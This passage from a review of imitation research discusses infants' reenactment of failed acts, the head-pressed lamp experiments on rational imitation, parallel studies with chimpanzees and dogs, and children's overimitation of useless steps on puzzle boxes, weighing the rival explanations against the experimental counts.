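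Two groups can also get the same score for different reasons. Infants who saw the beads in the cylinder had seen the result, while those who saw a failed attempt may have inferred it from the adult's goal. Holding the parts close together doesn't show the result either, but an adult who holds a loop a centimetre from a prong may seem about to hang it up.

In *Preschoolers’ behavioural reenactment of “failed attempts”* (2006), the same three researchers repeated their first experiment with 80 older children, aged about two and a half or three and a half. This time they counted only first actions. Children who saw the toy before and after now clearly did better than those who saw the unrelated handling, and about as well as those who saw failures. Children of these ages can read intentions in other tests, but the three-year-olds completed only 52% of the failed acts. They copied the miss on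 34% of their first tries, compared with 10% for the two-year-olds. The test can therefore underestimate what a child understands, because a three-year-old may know that the adult was trying to hang up the loop but drop it anyway because the adult did.

### Twelve months and eighteen

Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999), in *Re-enacting intended acts*, had already repeated Meltzoff's test with infants of two ages. According to figures quoted by Huang and colleagues, the 18-month-olds completed 72% of the failed acts, but the 12-month-olds seldom did. Infants of both ages did worse after seeing only the result than after seeing the whole act. The 18-month-olds also did worse after seeing only the result than after seeing a failed attempt, which counts against the idea that they only needed to learn how the toys fit together. Huang and colleagues reply that these infants never saw the toys in their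 starting position, and so had less to learn from than the infants in Huang's experiments.

The difference between the ages fits either explanation. Between 12 and 18 months, infants may begin to recognize unfulfilled goals, or they may get better at seeing what objects are good for. But much younger infants are sensitive to goals in simpler situations. Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024), in *Infant action understanding*, describe an earlier experiment in which 7-month-olds saw an adult reach for one of two toys and then tended to choose the same toy themselves. When she instead touched the toy with the back of her hand, which doesn't look like an attempt to get it, they chose at random.

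Infants' own experience also seems to help them understand other people's goals. Chung and colleagues gave 80 nine-month-olds a version of this test in which the adult put the crook of a cane around a toy without moving it. Infants who had first practised pulling toys towards themselves with a cane were better at choosing the adult's toy. The practice helped most for infants who started with weaker skills of this kind. A 12-month-old who doesn't complete a failed act may therefore understand goals in general but have too little experience with that sort of act.

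### What would count as copying a purpose

Each of Meltzoff's toys had one obvious use, which was also what the adult was trying to do with it. An infant could therefore have done the same thing by understanding either the adult's goal or the toy. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the demonstrator's purpose while keeping the objects and their movements the same. If observers then behave differently, they have responded to the purpose.

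The two toys in the reaching experiment come close to this, because the infants could pick up either one and the adult touched the same toy in both versions. But choosing a toy is much simpler than finishing what someone failed to do. For failed acts, the best object would have two equally easy uses. Some children would see a failed attempt at one use, and the rest would see a failed attempt at the other. The tube that opened at the caps or the middle had this advantage, but the children disliked breaking it. Even with a better object, researchers would need another control, because each attempt draws attention to a different part of the object.

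Another solution is to make two acts equally successful but show the children that only one was deliberate. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) did this with 20 infants in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*. An adult performed two actions on an object, and then something interesting happened, such as coloured lights coming on. She said "There!" after an intended action and "Woops!" after a supposedly accidental one. The infants copied almost twice as many of the intended actions as of the accidental ones. When she said "There!" after both, they typically copied both.

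This is better evidence that infants respond to purpose than the failed attempts are. The infants saw both actions in full, the two looked much alike, and the experimenters varied their order, so the infants could not have told from the object alone which action to copy. But they may have relied on the adult's voice. A baby who has often heard "Woops!" when something spills could learn to avoid whatever comes just before it, without knowing what the speaker meant to do. Carpenter and colleagues say only that infants under 18 months "may understand something" about intentions.

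Knowing someone's purpose in advance can also help a child learn from her. Carpenter, Call and Tomasello tested this in 2002 by showing two-year-olds a complex task, as Carpenter and Call describe in their review. Some children knew what the adult was trying to do before she began, for example because they had watched her use other pieces of apparatus. These children succeeded at the task, while those who didn't know her aim failed. This suggests that, by the age of two, children can make use of a prior intention, the kind that Meltzoff doubted 18-month-olds think about. But watching the adult use similar equipment may also have taught the children what it does, in which case their success isn't clear evidence that they understood her purpose.

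### Chimpanzees and failed attempts

Researchers have given chimpanzees versions of the same tests, with conflicting results. In a study by Myowa-Yamakoshi and Matsuzawa in 2000, chimpanzees watched an experimenter either open a box or try and fail. They seldom opened the boxes in either case. Since even a successful demonstration didn't help them, the experiment can't show whether they understood a failed one. In another study, chimpanzees that watched a failed attempt to open a tube tried the other way into it. They may have wanted to open it by a better method, or they may just have learned that the first way didn't work.

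Tomasello and Carpenter got a different result in 2005 with three young chimpanzees that humans had raised in a nursery. Carpenter and Call report that the chimpanzees completed an act more often after watching an experimenter try and fail to do it than after watching her merely handle the objects. They also copied more intended than accidental actions, and in both respects they behaved like human infants. But they did not copy the experimenter's particular way of doing things. When she pushed a light panel with her fist instead of her open hand, they reproduced the result but were no more likely to use a fist.

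If the three chimpanzees did read the experimenter's goals, copying goals does not depend on copying actions. But three is a very small sample, and the affordance explanation applies to chimpanzees as much as to children. The chimpanzees did better after failed attempts than after simple handling, the comparison that Huang and colleagues consider inadequate. Affordances are a weaker explanation for the result with accidental actions, although these chimpanzees had grown up around human voices and may have learned what usually follows a "Woops!".

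The two studies can't settle whether upbringing explains the difference between them, because they used different tasks as well as different animals. Carpenter and Call discuss the first among studies of apes raised by their mothers. They think mother-raised chimpanzees do understand something about what others want, but that it is unclear whether the chimpanzees use this understanding when they learn by watching.

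Researchers also disagree about what a human upbringing does to an ape. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, describes views ranging from the idea that it makes an ape's mind more like a human's to the idea that it only gives the ape more skills for dealing with people and their things. In Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and Kruger's comparison, children of two and a half copied simple, familiar actions almost twice as accurately as the apes raised by humans. Subiaul argues from such gaps that upbringing alone can't explain the difference between the species. But this argument is about copying actions, which the three nursery-raised chimpanzees did worst at. They succeeded at copying goals, and a human upbringing might help with that simply by making human behaviour familiar. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, apes that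 have spent more time with people are also better at finding food that a person points to, but other apes can learn to follow a point after about a dozen tries.

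## The lamp switched on with the forehead: do infants and apes weigh the reasons?

When an adult reaches an obvious goal in a strange way, an infant who is watching has to decide whether the strange part matters. Meltzoff set up a situation like this in 1988, seven years before he published his work on failed attempts. An experimenter leaned forward and lit up a panel by pressing it with his forehead. The 14-month-olds who watched could not touch the panel that day, but when they were given it a week later, eight of the 12 put their heads to it. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that this was the only one of Meltzoff's six tasks in which no infant in the control groups produced the action unprompted.

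Infants who switch on the lamp with their foreheads after watching an adult do it almost certainly learned to do so from the demonstration. Their copying is puzzling, because pressing the lamp with a hand is easier and produces the same light.

### Free hands and a blanket

Gergely, Bekkering and Király offered an explanation in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (2002). In their version, an adult pretended to be cold and put a blanket round her shoulders. She let it hang loose for some 14-month-olds, with her hands on the table in plain view, and held it closed with both hands for others. She then bent down and lit a lamp with her forehead. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her hands free used their foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her holding the blanket. With only 27 infants, these percentages correspond to nine out of 13 and three out of 14.

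Every infant in both groups also used a hand at least once, and usually did so first. Most of the 69% who used their heads had already pressed the lamp by hand, so they were adding the odd method to the easy one rather than replacing it.

Gergely and colleagues called this rational imitation, meaning that infants copy an unusual action only when the demonstrator's circumstances do not explain why she used it. The reasoning they attribute to the infant runs roughly as follows:

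1. The adult wants the lamp on, and she is using her forehead to do it.
2. People reach their goals by the easiest means open to them, and a hand is normally easier than a forehead.
3. If she is holding a blanket, her forehead is the easiest means she has. The infant's own hands are free, so the infant can ignore the forehead and press with a hand.
4. If her hands are free, she could have used them and chose not to. She must have had a reason, so her method is worth trying.

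Step 2 is what Gergely and the psychologist Gergely Csibra call the principle of rational action. It lets an infant who knows any two of the goal, the action and the constraints of the situation work out the third. *Beyond rational imitation* (Király, Csibra and Gergely, 2013) cites many studies in which infants seem to reason this way about actions they only watch. For instance, infants tend to look longer when an actor takes a roundabout route to an object although a direct one is open. One can also write the argument as a Bayesian calculation, in which a forehead press is better evidence of a special reason when the hands are free.

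### Repeating the experiment

Király and colleagues found the same difference between free and occupied hands. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) also found it in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, but argued that the usual explanation was wrong. Heimann and colleagues expected to find it but did not.

| Study | Used the head after seeing free hands | Used the head after seeing occupied or covered hands |
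|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Király and colleagues | 11 of 17 (65%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

The last three teams counted an infant as copying if its head touched the lamp or came within 10 centimetres of it.

Heimann and colleagues tested 30 children of about 16 and a half months in a laboratory, and 33 of about 13 months at home or in day care. Whether the adult's hands were visible made no difference in either setting. Only two of 41 children who saw no demonstration used their heads, so the children who saw one learned the action from it. With 63 children in all, a gap as wide as 69% to 21% would very probably have shown up.

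The procedures differed in a way that may matter, however. Király's demonstrator shuddered and told a colleague that she was cold before asking for the blanket. Heimann's demonstrators wrapped themselves up without shivering or mentioning the cold. An infant who doesn't know why someone is holding a blanket may not realize that the person's hands are busy. Heimann and colleagues accept that this could explain their result, but point out that Zmyj, Daum and Aschersleben found the difference in 2009 without any spoken explanation. In that experiment, 12-month-olds copied selectively only when ties held the adult's hands to the table, not when her hands were just covered, and nine-month-olds did not copy selectively at all. Perhaps infants need to see the constraint or have someone act it out.

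*Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006) reported a positive result with a different task from the lamp. An adult walked a toy dog up to the door of a cardboard house, paused, and then made it leap in through the chimney. Half of the 32 infants saw this with the door locked, and half with the door wide open. The door was open for all of them when they took their turn. Thirteen of the 16 who had seen the open door used the chimney at least once in two trials, compared with seven of the 16 who had seen the locked door. As with the lamp, the infants did not abandon the easy method, and those who used both routes in a single trial always used the door first.

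This result is useful because the adult moved the dog in the same way for both groups, so no difference in her posture or clothing can explain it. But the groups differed reliably only on the second trial. Also, the adult tapped the door and told every infant that it was open, which was a change only for infants who had seen it locked. Those infants may have gone for the door because it had just opened.

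All these experiments are small, and they vary in how long the infants waited and how long they had to respond. A replication by many laboratories using the same procedure would settle more than another small study.

### Hands on the table

Bekkering, who helped design the blanket experiment, later worked with Markus Paulus and others on an explanation that doesn't require infants to reason about the adult. They noticed that infants who lower their heads to the lamp always put their hands on the table beside it to keep steady. The adult with free hands had done this too, but the adult with the blanket had not.

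Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, calls the mechanism motor resonance. Watching an action activates the parts of the brain that the observer would use to perform it, and the activation is stronger for actions the observer can already do. When an infant sees an adult press the lamp with the forehead while resting both hands on the table, the movement is close to how the infant would do it, so the infant is more likely to make the same movement.

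Paulus, Hunnius, Vissers and Bekkering tested this in 2011 by varying whether the adult's hands were free separately from whether they were on the table. In one condition she held her hands in the air, where they were free but gave her no support. In another she rested them on two balls on the table, so that they were in the right place but in use. If infants reason about constraints, they should copy her when her hands are in the air and not when they are on the balls. Instead, they copied her a lot when her hands were on the balls and little when they were in the air.

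This is a serious problem for rational imitation, although the condition with the balls is debatable. An infant might see that an adult with her hands on two balls can let go at any moment, whereas an adult holding a blanket closed because she is cold has a reason to keep holding it.

In another condition, a large red button held the blanket closed, so the adult's hands were free but hidden under it. Infants copied her less often than they copied the adult with her hands on the table. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* that hidden hands may look occupied, and that nobody knows whether infants this age understand what a button does.

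Buttelmann and Zmyj raise the same objection to a variant in which an adult wearing the buttoned blanket first pressed the lamp with her hand, which did nothing, and then lit it with her forehead. Infants who saw this had an excellent reason to use their heads, but did so less often than infants in the ordinary free-hands condition. Buttelmann and Zmyj point out that the lamp was switched off when the infants received it, so those who tried it by hand first may have decided that it was broken. They also think that rational imitation makes no clear prediction here, because the adult and the infant faced the same obstacle. This second point is harder to accept, because an infant who reasons about means and ends should use its forehead if nothing else works.

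The best evidence for motor resonance may come from a later experiment by Paulus and colleagues, which Heimann and colleagues describe. They mounted the lamp so that infants could lean towards it without putting their hands on the table. This did not change the adult's reasons for using her head, so on the rational account the blanket should still have had an effect. But the effect disappeared, as one would expect if the match in posture had caused the effect.

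The infants' own movements fit motor resonance less well. Király and colleagues recorded how each of 28 infants first brought its head to the lamp. Ten used their mouths, four their noses and three a cheek, while eight came close without touching. Only three used their foreheads, as the adult had. Infants who have seen no demonstration rarely bring their heads to the lamp, so these infants were probably not just mouthing a new toy. They seem to have learned that the head should go to the lamp, but not to have copied the adult's movement. Motor resonance could still explain why they leaned forward at all, but it was supposed to be a mechanism for copying movements, and most of these infants copied the movement poorly.

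### A distracting blanket

An adult covered by a blanket from the neck down is an unusual sight. Beisert and colleagues suggest that the blanket drew infants' attention away from the forehead, so they learned less about the forehead. They tested this with 58 infants, half of them in two new conditions.

In the first new condition, the adult wrapped herself in the blanket at the start of a five-minute warm-up and kept it on. She played ball with the infant by kicking and relied on the parent for help at the table. By the time she pressed the lamp, the infant was used to the blanket and had had plenty of time to notice that she was not using her hands. On the rational account, noticing this should have made copying even less likely. Yet 11 of 15 infants (73%) used their heads, about the same share as when her hands were free and a much higher share than when the blanket was new (4 of 14).

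In the second new condition the adult's hands were free, but two boxes with red smiley faces stood on either side of her. Eight of 15 infants (53%) copied her, a rate between those of the two original conditions and not reliably different from either. Beisert and colleagues report a significant trend across the three conditions, from free hands through smileys to occupied hands, but it includes the original two groups, which everyone already agreed were different, so it is weak evidence about the smileys. They describe their results as the exact opposite of what rational imitation predicts, which is fair for the familiar blanket but overstates the smiley result.

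The result with the familiar blanket is also hard for motor resonance to explain, because the adult's hands were nowhere near the table. Beisert and colleagues can also account for Paulus's results. Hands held in the air and a blanket with a big button are both strange and draw attention. The balls were less distracting because the adult had already stopped playing with them.

This explanation can fit almost any result, because whenever infants copy little, one can find something in the scene that might have distracted them. A proper test would measure where they looked, for example with an eye tracker. Király and colleagues timed how long infants watched the adult, and found that those who copied her and those who did not had both watched for about 34 seconds. They take this as evidence against distraction. But an infant staring at the blanket is also looking at the adult, so viewing time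 doesn't distinguish attention to the blanket from attention to what she did.

Heimann's results are a problem for all three explanations. If infants reason about the adult, match her posture or get distracted by her blanket, covering her hands should have reduced copying, and it did not. Distraction is perhaps the easiest to reconcile with the results, because an adult who quietly puts on a blanket draws less attention to it than one who shivers and asks for it. In the home study, half of the adults whose hands were visible had wrapped the blanket round their bodies, and this made no difference. That is slight evidence against distraction, but each version had only about eight children.

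### What an infant would have to work out

Paulus also argues, separately from the experiments, that one-year-olds cannot reason as rational imitation requires. He identifies three abilities that rational imitation depends on and cites evidence that each develops later.

The infant must first know what another person can do. Paulus and Moore found that two-and-a-half-year-olds had trouble choosing a suitable helper, such as a tall person to fetch something from a high cupboard. The infant must also relate the adult's body to its own. Brownell and colleagues asked children to put stickers on their own bodies in the same places they had seen them on someone else's, and 20-month-olds got only about a fifth of the placements right. Finally, the infant must consider what the adult could have done but did not. Beck and colleagues showed children a ball rolling out of one of two exits and asked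 whether it could have gone anywhere else. Three- and four-year-olds answered correctly in 66% of trials, where guessing would give 50%.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. The older children had to point, place stickers or answer questions, which takes skills that the lamp task does not. The lamp task is also easier than choosing a helper, because the infant only has to notice whether the adult's hands are busy. Fourteen-month-olds do bring their heads to the lamp after seeing an adult do so, which the sticker test seems to rule out. Paulus can answer that they do this through an automatic link between seeing and doing, and that only reasoning about bodies needs an explicit map of them.

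Paulus also objects that saying infants apply a principle of rational action only renames their ability to judge whether an action is efficient, and doesn't explain it. His demand for a mechanism is reasonable, but infants may still judge efficiency even if nobody has explained how.

Some evidence that infants do comes from experiments in which they watch and do not have to copy anything. Yasuda, Li and colleagues (2025), in *15‐Month‐Olds’ Understanding of Imitation in Social and Instrumental Contexts*, describe a study by Liberman, Kinzler and Woodward in which two people each turned on a light with their heads. Infants expected the two to be friendly with each other if they had done it for no visible reason, but not if blankets had been wrapped round their arms, apparently because the blankets explained why both had used their heads.

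Yasuda and colleagues replaced the people and blankets with simple shapes moving around a grid, one of which repeated the movements of another. The 15-month-olds who watched looked longer when the imitating shape later approached a shape it had not imitated, as if this surprised them. They no longer seemed surprised when the same path had taken the imitator round an obstacle to touch an object and change its colour. These infants may have taken obstacles and goals into account, although the colour change might also have distracted them. Neither experiment shows that infants use such judgements to decide what to copy, but Paulus's claim that infants cannot make them looks too strong.

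### Demonstrations meant for the infant

Two of the three researchers behind the original experiment later criticized its explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely object that the explanation's appeal to rationality was impossible to falsify, because researchers took the results as evidence that infants were being rational whether or not the infants copied the forehead action.

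The charge is slightly unfair, because rational imitation predicts a difference between the two groups, and that prediction can fail, as it did in Heimann's study. But the charge does expose the weak part of the argument. An infant that has just lit the lamp with its hand knows that the hand works, so if it cares about efficiency, it has no obvious reason to try its head.

The revised explanation draws on Csibra and Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy. Much of what people do with objects is causally opaque to newcomers, who cannot work out alone why it is done that way. Eating with cutlery, for example, is harder than eating with fingers, and a child would not deduce the custom from the food. The theory is that infants are prepared to learn such things from adults who address them, and that ostensive cues, such as eye contact or the infant's name, lead them to expect something new and worth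 knowing, even if the action looks inefficient.

On this view, the infant breaks down what it has seen into a main goal and subgoals. The main goal is to light the lamp, and the first subgoal is to touch it. If the adult's hands are holding a blanket, that explains why she touches the lamp with her forehead. If her hands are free, the infant adds a second subgoal, to touch the lamp with the head. When its own turn comes, it meets each subgoal in whatever way is convenient, touching the lamp first with a hand and then with some part of its head.

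This explains two facts that the original account did not. Infants use both methods because they have learned two things, and they use their mouths and noses because they learned to touch the lamp with the head. Király and colleagues conclude that the process is essentially emulation. If they are right, infants in the most famous example of copying an odd action are copying an outcome, though a smaller one than the light coming on.

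To test the role of ostensive cues, they repeated the blanket experiment with and without them. In the communicative version, the adult called the infant by name and made eye contact between presses. In the non-communicative version, the infant was playing with a parent on the floor about two metres away when the adult walked in, and she never looked at the infant or spoke to it. A buzzer attracted the infant's attention, and she could tell from a hidden light when it was watching. Each infant then spent ten minutes outside the laboratory before getting the lamp.

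| | Used the head after seeing free hands | Used the head after seeing occupied hands |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Adult ignored the infant | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |

The adult's hands made a difference only when she addressed the infant. A difference this large in the pattern between the two versions would arise by chance about 12 times in 1,000. Király and colleagues argue that this is also evidence against explanations based on motor resonance or distraction, since the adult's movements and her blanket were the same in both versions. The argument would be stronger if the infants had watched from the same place each time. Those who watched from the floor, two metres away and with toys around, may not have noticed what her hands were doing.

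The counts do not support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that infants copied the arbitrary action only after a communicative demonstration. Thirteen of the 35 infants the adult ignored used their heads (37%), compared with 15 of the 34 she addressed (44%). Infants who see no demonstration almost never do this, so the ignored infants had learned it too. Natural pedagogy predicts that ostensive cues matter most when the adult's hands are free, but even among infants who saw free hands, 11 she addressed and five she ignored used their heads, a difference chance would produce about eight times in 100. Part of the overall pattern comes from ignored infants who saw occupied hands and copied unexpectedly often, which natural pedagogy does not explain.

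The adult who addressed the infant also stayed in the room while it played with the lamp, and the one who ignored it did not, so the infants might have been copying to please her. A second experiment tested this, with an adult who always addressed the infant and always had her hands free. A week after the demonstration, nine of 13 infants used their heads when she was present, and nine of 18 did so with only a parent there. The difference is not significant, and Király and colleagues infer that the infants had learned how to use the lamp and were not just being sociable. But with so few infants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of her presence. In an earlier experiment by Király with a harder tool, 93% of infants attempted the adult's method when she was present and 65% when she was away.

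A third group in the second experiment saw the adult stop about two centimetres above the lamp, which stayed dark. Only one of 14 infants copied her. Eye contact and a name are therefore not enough to make infants copy any odd movement, and infants also seem to need an outcome to connect it with. Paulus and colleagues had also found that infants copy less when the lamp does not light, but they argue that the infant automatically associates the movement with a striking effect, so without an effect there is nothing to associate. Both explanations fit this result, but they differ over whether the infant has to understand the action as a means to an end.

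What infants already know also seems to matter. Király and colleagues cite work by Pinkham and Jaswal in which children who had learned how to operate an object did not adopt a clumsier method from an adult who addressed them. This may be relevant to Heimann's home study, in which children played with the lamp for at least 40 seconds before the demonstration. Afterwards, only six of the 33 used their heads within the first 20 seconds, although 14 did so eventually. Király and colleagues think the same readiness to learn customs whose purpose is unclear can lead older children to overimitate, copying steps that visibly contribute nothing to the result.

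### Who is doing the demonstrating

If infants copy odd actions to learn local customs, they should be choosy about whom they learn from. Altınok, Király and Gergely, in *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members* (2022), tested this with 48 Hungarian 18-month-olds. A woman greeted the infant and told a story in either Hungarian or Turkish. She then silently pressed the lamp with her forehead three times, keeping her hands on the table and looking at the infant and smiling between presses. Then she pushed the lamp across to the infant and left the room.

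Thirteen of 16 infants used their heads after watching the Hungarian speaker, compared with four of 16 who watched the Turkish speaker and two of 16 who saw no demonstration. Infants watched both women almost continuously, so inattention does not explain the gap. Both women took up the same posture, so motor resonance does not explain it either. Both also made eye contact and smiled, so if natural pedagogy is right, infants must weigh something besides those cues.

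One weakness is that each language had only one speaker. The infants may have preferred one woman for reasons unrelated to her language, even though they had played with both beforehand. They may also have found the greeting less inviting when they could not understand it. Earlier results conflict too. Buttelmann and colleagues found a preference for speakers of the infant's own language in 14-month-olds who watched a video, but Howard and colleagues found it in 19-month-olds with video and not with a live adult. Altınok and colleagues did find it with a live adult. Because neither woman had a blanket or any other constraint, the experiment tests whom infants trust and cannot show whether they weigh an adult's reasons.

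### Chimpanzees and dogs

Buttelmann and colleagues gave a version of the test to six enculturated chimpanzees in 2007. They reported that the chimpanzees, like the infants, copied an unusual action more often when the human demonstrator had been free to do something else.

Apes like these, which copy actions better than mother-raised apes do, had the best chance of passing. But Subiaul warns that even they copy familiar actions far better than new ones, so the six chimpanzees might have been repeating actions they already knew. That would help explain why they could copy, but not why they copied more when the human had a choice.

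Paulus doubts that the chimpanzees understood the human's constraints. He cites five experiments by Vonk and Subiaul in which chimpanzees could ask one of two people for a tray of food. Only one person could use the hands or feet needed to move the tray, and the chimpanzees did not reliably choose that person. These results are a good reason for caution, but begging is different from copying. A chimpanzee that wants food may approach anyone nearby, even if it has noticed that they can't move the tray.

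The dog experiment, by Range, Virányi and Huber, also dates from 2007. A trained dog pulled a rod with her paw, although dogs prefer to use their mouths. Sometimes she was carrying a ball in her mouth, which explained why she used her paw, and sometimes her mouth was empty. Huber reports in *Popperian Dogs* (2026) that dogs that had seen her with the ball used their mouths, while those that had seen her with an empty mouth copied her use of the paw.

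In *Do dogs distinguish rational from irrational acts?* (2011), Kaminski and colleagues challenged this interpretation. Beisert and colleagues likewise suspect that distraction explains the results with dogs and chimpanzees. A ball is at least as interesting to a dog as a blanket is to a baby, and a dog watching the ball may not have noticed the paw. Seeing a mouth grip something might also have prompted the observers to use their own mouths. Beisert and colleagues add that success in such different animals makes a simple explanation more likely. That argument is weaker because it assumes that dogs cannot judge efficiency, which the experiment was meant to test.

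Huber still counts selective imitation among the abilities of dogs, but leaves open whether dogs need to attribute thoughts to the demonstrator. They might only compare the action, the result and the visible obstacles. Researchers disagree in the same way about infants. Gergely and Csibra's principle requires an infant to judge only whether an action suits the situation, whereas Schwier and colleagues credit 12-month-olds with some understanding that the adult made a choice. One could test between these views with a demonstrator who wrongly believes that a door is locked. She would have a reason to use the chimney, but only an observer that tracked her beliefs would know it.

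## The puzzle box: copying steps that do nothing

When an infant presses a lamp with its head, the lamp lights. Older children also copy steps that have no effect on the result, even when they can see that the steps do nothing. Horner and Whiten (2005) ran the experiment that made this overimitation famous. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, they asked whether chimpanzees and children copy less of a demonstration when they can see how the device works.

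### The opaque box and the clear box

Horner and Whiten used two boxes, identical except that one was transparent and the other opaque. Each had a hole in the top, blocked by a bolt, and a hole in the front, covered by a small door. A sloping tube behind the front hole held the food. The top hole led only to a barrier, so a rod pushed in there could not reach the food.

A woman demonstrated with a metal rod. She hit the bolt three times, pushed or dragged it out of the way and poked the rod into the top hole, none of which helped get the food out. Then she lifted or slid the door, put the rod into the front hole and pulled out the food. In the clear box, observers could see the rod stop at the barrier. The tube was black in both boxes, so observers couldn't find the right hole just by looking for the food.

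Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six took part at the Ngamba Island sanctuary. Each watched three demonstrations before its first turn and one more before each of its next two turns. After a break, it did the same with the other box. The same woman later showed the boxes to 16 children aged three and four, with a sticker instead of food. Horner and Whiten counted how often each observer put the rod into each hole. The table gives the median share of insertions that went into the useless top hole.

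| Observers | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Six chimpanzees | Opaque: 59% | Clear: 6% |
| Six chimpanzees | Clear: 0% | Opaque: 8% |
| Eight children | Opaque: 71% | Clear: 80% |
| Eight children | Clear: 75% | Opaque: 80% |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box used the useless top hole a lot, then almost stopped once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box mostly ignored the hole, and went on ignoring it when they got the opaque box, apparently because they had already learned that it led nowhere. The children kept using it with both boxes, whichever came first.

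A chimpanzee can work out that the top hole is useless only if it knows that a tool must touch the food and that a clear barrier will stop the tool. Horner and Whiten tested the same chimpanzees on both points. The chimpanzees' median score was 80% correct when they chose between two rakes, only one of which could reach the food, and 75% when a transparent panel blocked one of two boxes.

It is less clear what the chimpanzees copied when the box was opaque. None of them tried the box without a demonstration, so nobody knows how often a chimpanzee with a rod would poke it into the top hole anyway. Most found a gap behind the bolt and slipped the rod through without removing the bolt, and the five that did remove it did not consistently use the method they had seen. They seem to have learned more about where the rod goes than about how the woman moved. They tended to open the door the way she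 did, but they could have been copying the door's movement rather than hers.

The children matched her much more closely, and almost always used her method for both the bolt and the door. A wish to please her doesn't obviously explain this. Children in a pilot study had said the game was about copying, so in the experiment she told each child to do whatever was necessary to get the sticker, then left the room while a hidden camera filmed. Children typically put the bolt and door back before calling her, which removed the evidence of what they had done.

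### Mistaken beliefs about the box

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named the behaviour and argued that it comes from a mistake about causes. Adults usually have a reason for what they do to an object, and children often cannot see how the object works. Lyons and colleagues proposed that children therefore automatically assume that every deliberate action on a new object is necessary, even when they can see that it isn't. If so, children should keep copying useless steps even when they are trying not to.

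The researchers first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless steps. An experimenter took a toy dinosaur out of each of eight familiar containers with a useless step, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. The children said which actions he had to do and which were silly, and he praised them for correct answers. He then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent puzzle object, again with a useless step, and left the child to get it out "however you want".

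Depending on the object, the odds that the children performed the useless steps were 5 to 147 times higher than for children who had seen no demonstration. The children who had done best in training copied as much as the others.

Next, the experimenter said the study was over and gave the child a prize. He then pretended to be in a hurry and asked the child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Children copied about as much as before with two of the three objects. With the third they copied less, but still four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration. Finally, Lyons and colleagues warned 29 other children not to do anything "silly and extra", and found no significant drop in copying.

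These are the strongest results for the mistaken-belief explanation, but they leave some room for doubt. The children had already opened the objects once by the time the experimenter asked for help with the turtles, so they may just have repeated what had worked. The warned group was also small, and each child in it tried only one of two objects, so the study could have missed a moderate drop in copying.

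The children did not copy every detail. One object contained a metal basket, which the experimenter turned for no purpose. When he turned it with an awkward handle near the middle, 78% of the children who copied the turn did it an easier way. Like the infants who touched the lamp with their mouths and noses, they copied a small outcome along the way to the main one, but not the hand movement that produced it.

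Children also copy steps that they consider pointless, which is the main difficulty for this explanation. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, gave 94 children aged five to eight very simple tasks, such as getting a toy duck out of a transparent box. The demonstrator tapped the lid twice before lifting it. The children were told to get the duck out as quickly as they could, yet 62% copied at least one of five such steps.

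Afterwards the children rated each action from sensible to silly. Relative to the useful steps, they rated the useless steps they had copied as slightly sillier than the useless steps they had left out. They are therefore unlikely to have thought that the silly steps made the box open. But they were mostly older than the children in Lyons's experiments, and Marsh and colleagues suggest that mistaken beliefs may matter more before age five and social reasons more after it.

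### Learning how one ought to do it

Kenward, Karlsson and Persson argued in 2011 that a child may know a step does nothing to the box and still think it is part of the proper way to open it. In their experiment, as Marsh and colleagues describe it, five-year-olds were asked before their turn whether they would perform a useless step, and why. Of those who then performed it, only 10% had said it was needed to get the result, and the rest could not give a reason.

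In a later experiment by Kenward, preschoolers protested when somebody else left out the useless step. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) explain that a norm should lead to this because it applies to everyone, so leaving the step out is a mistake no matter who does it. A child who copied only to get on with the demonstrator would have no reason to correct a third person, but a child who thought the step was necessary might. Protest is therefore better evidence against affiliation than against mistaken belief. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) concluded from their own experiments that norms explained the results better than either of these.

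How an adult describes an action also affects whether children copy it. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025) reviews studies in which children aged three to six copied more useless steps when the adult presented them as a convention than as a means to an end. A child's belief about how the box works should not depend on how the adult presents the steps.

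Rizvanović and colleagues expected children to see a useless step as more of a convention if two people performed it together. They tested 101 children in Vienna and Budapest with a wooden box that one or two people could operate. The children copied the useless step at similar rates after watching one person or two, and whether the step required coordination made no clear difference. Perhaps one confident adult is enough to make an action look like a convention. The box was also opaque, so the children had more reason than usual to think the step did something.

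The interviews are weaker evidence that children are following norms than they may appear. A child who cannot say why a step matters may be following a rule, or may suspect that the step has a physical purpose nobody has explained. Children also copy steps that touch the box much more than steps that do not, and it is not obvious why a norm would apply more to some useless steps than to others.

### Copying to be like someone

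Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) describe another explanation, in which children perform a useless step because they want to affiliate with someone, usually the person who showed it to them. Some of the best evidence comes from a 2011 experiment by Nielsen and Blank. Four- and five-year-olds watched one adult open a box with useless steps and another open it without them. One adult then left. The children copied the useless steps more if the adult who had performed them stayed.

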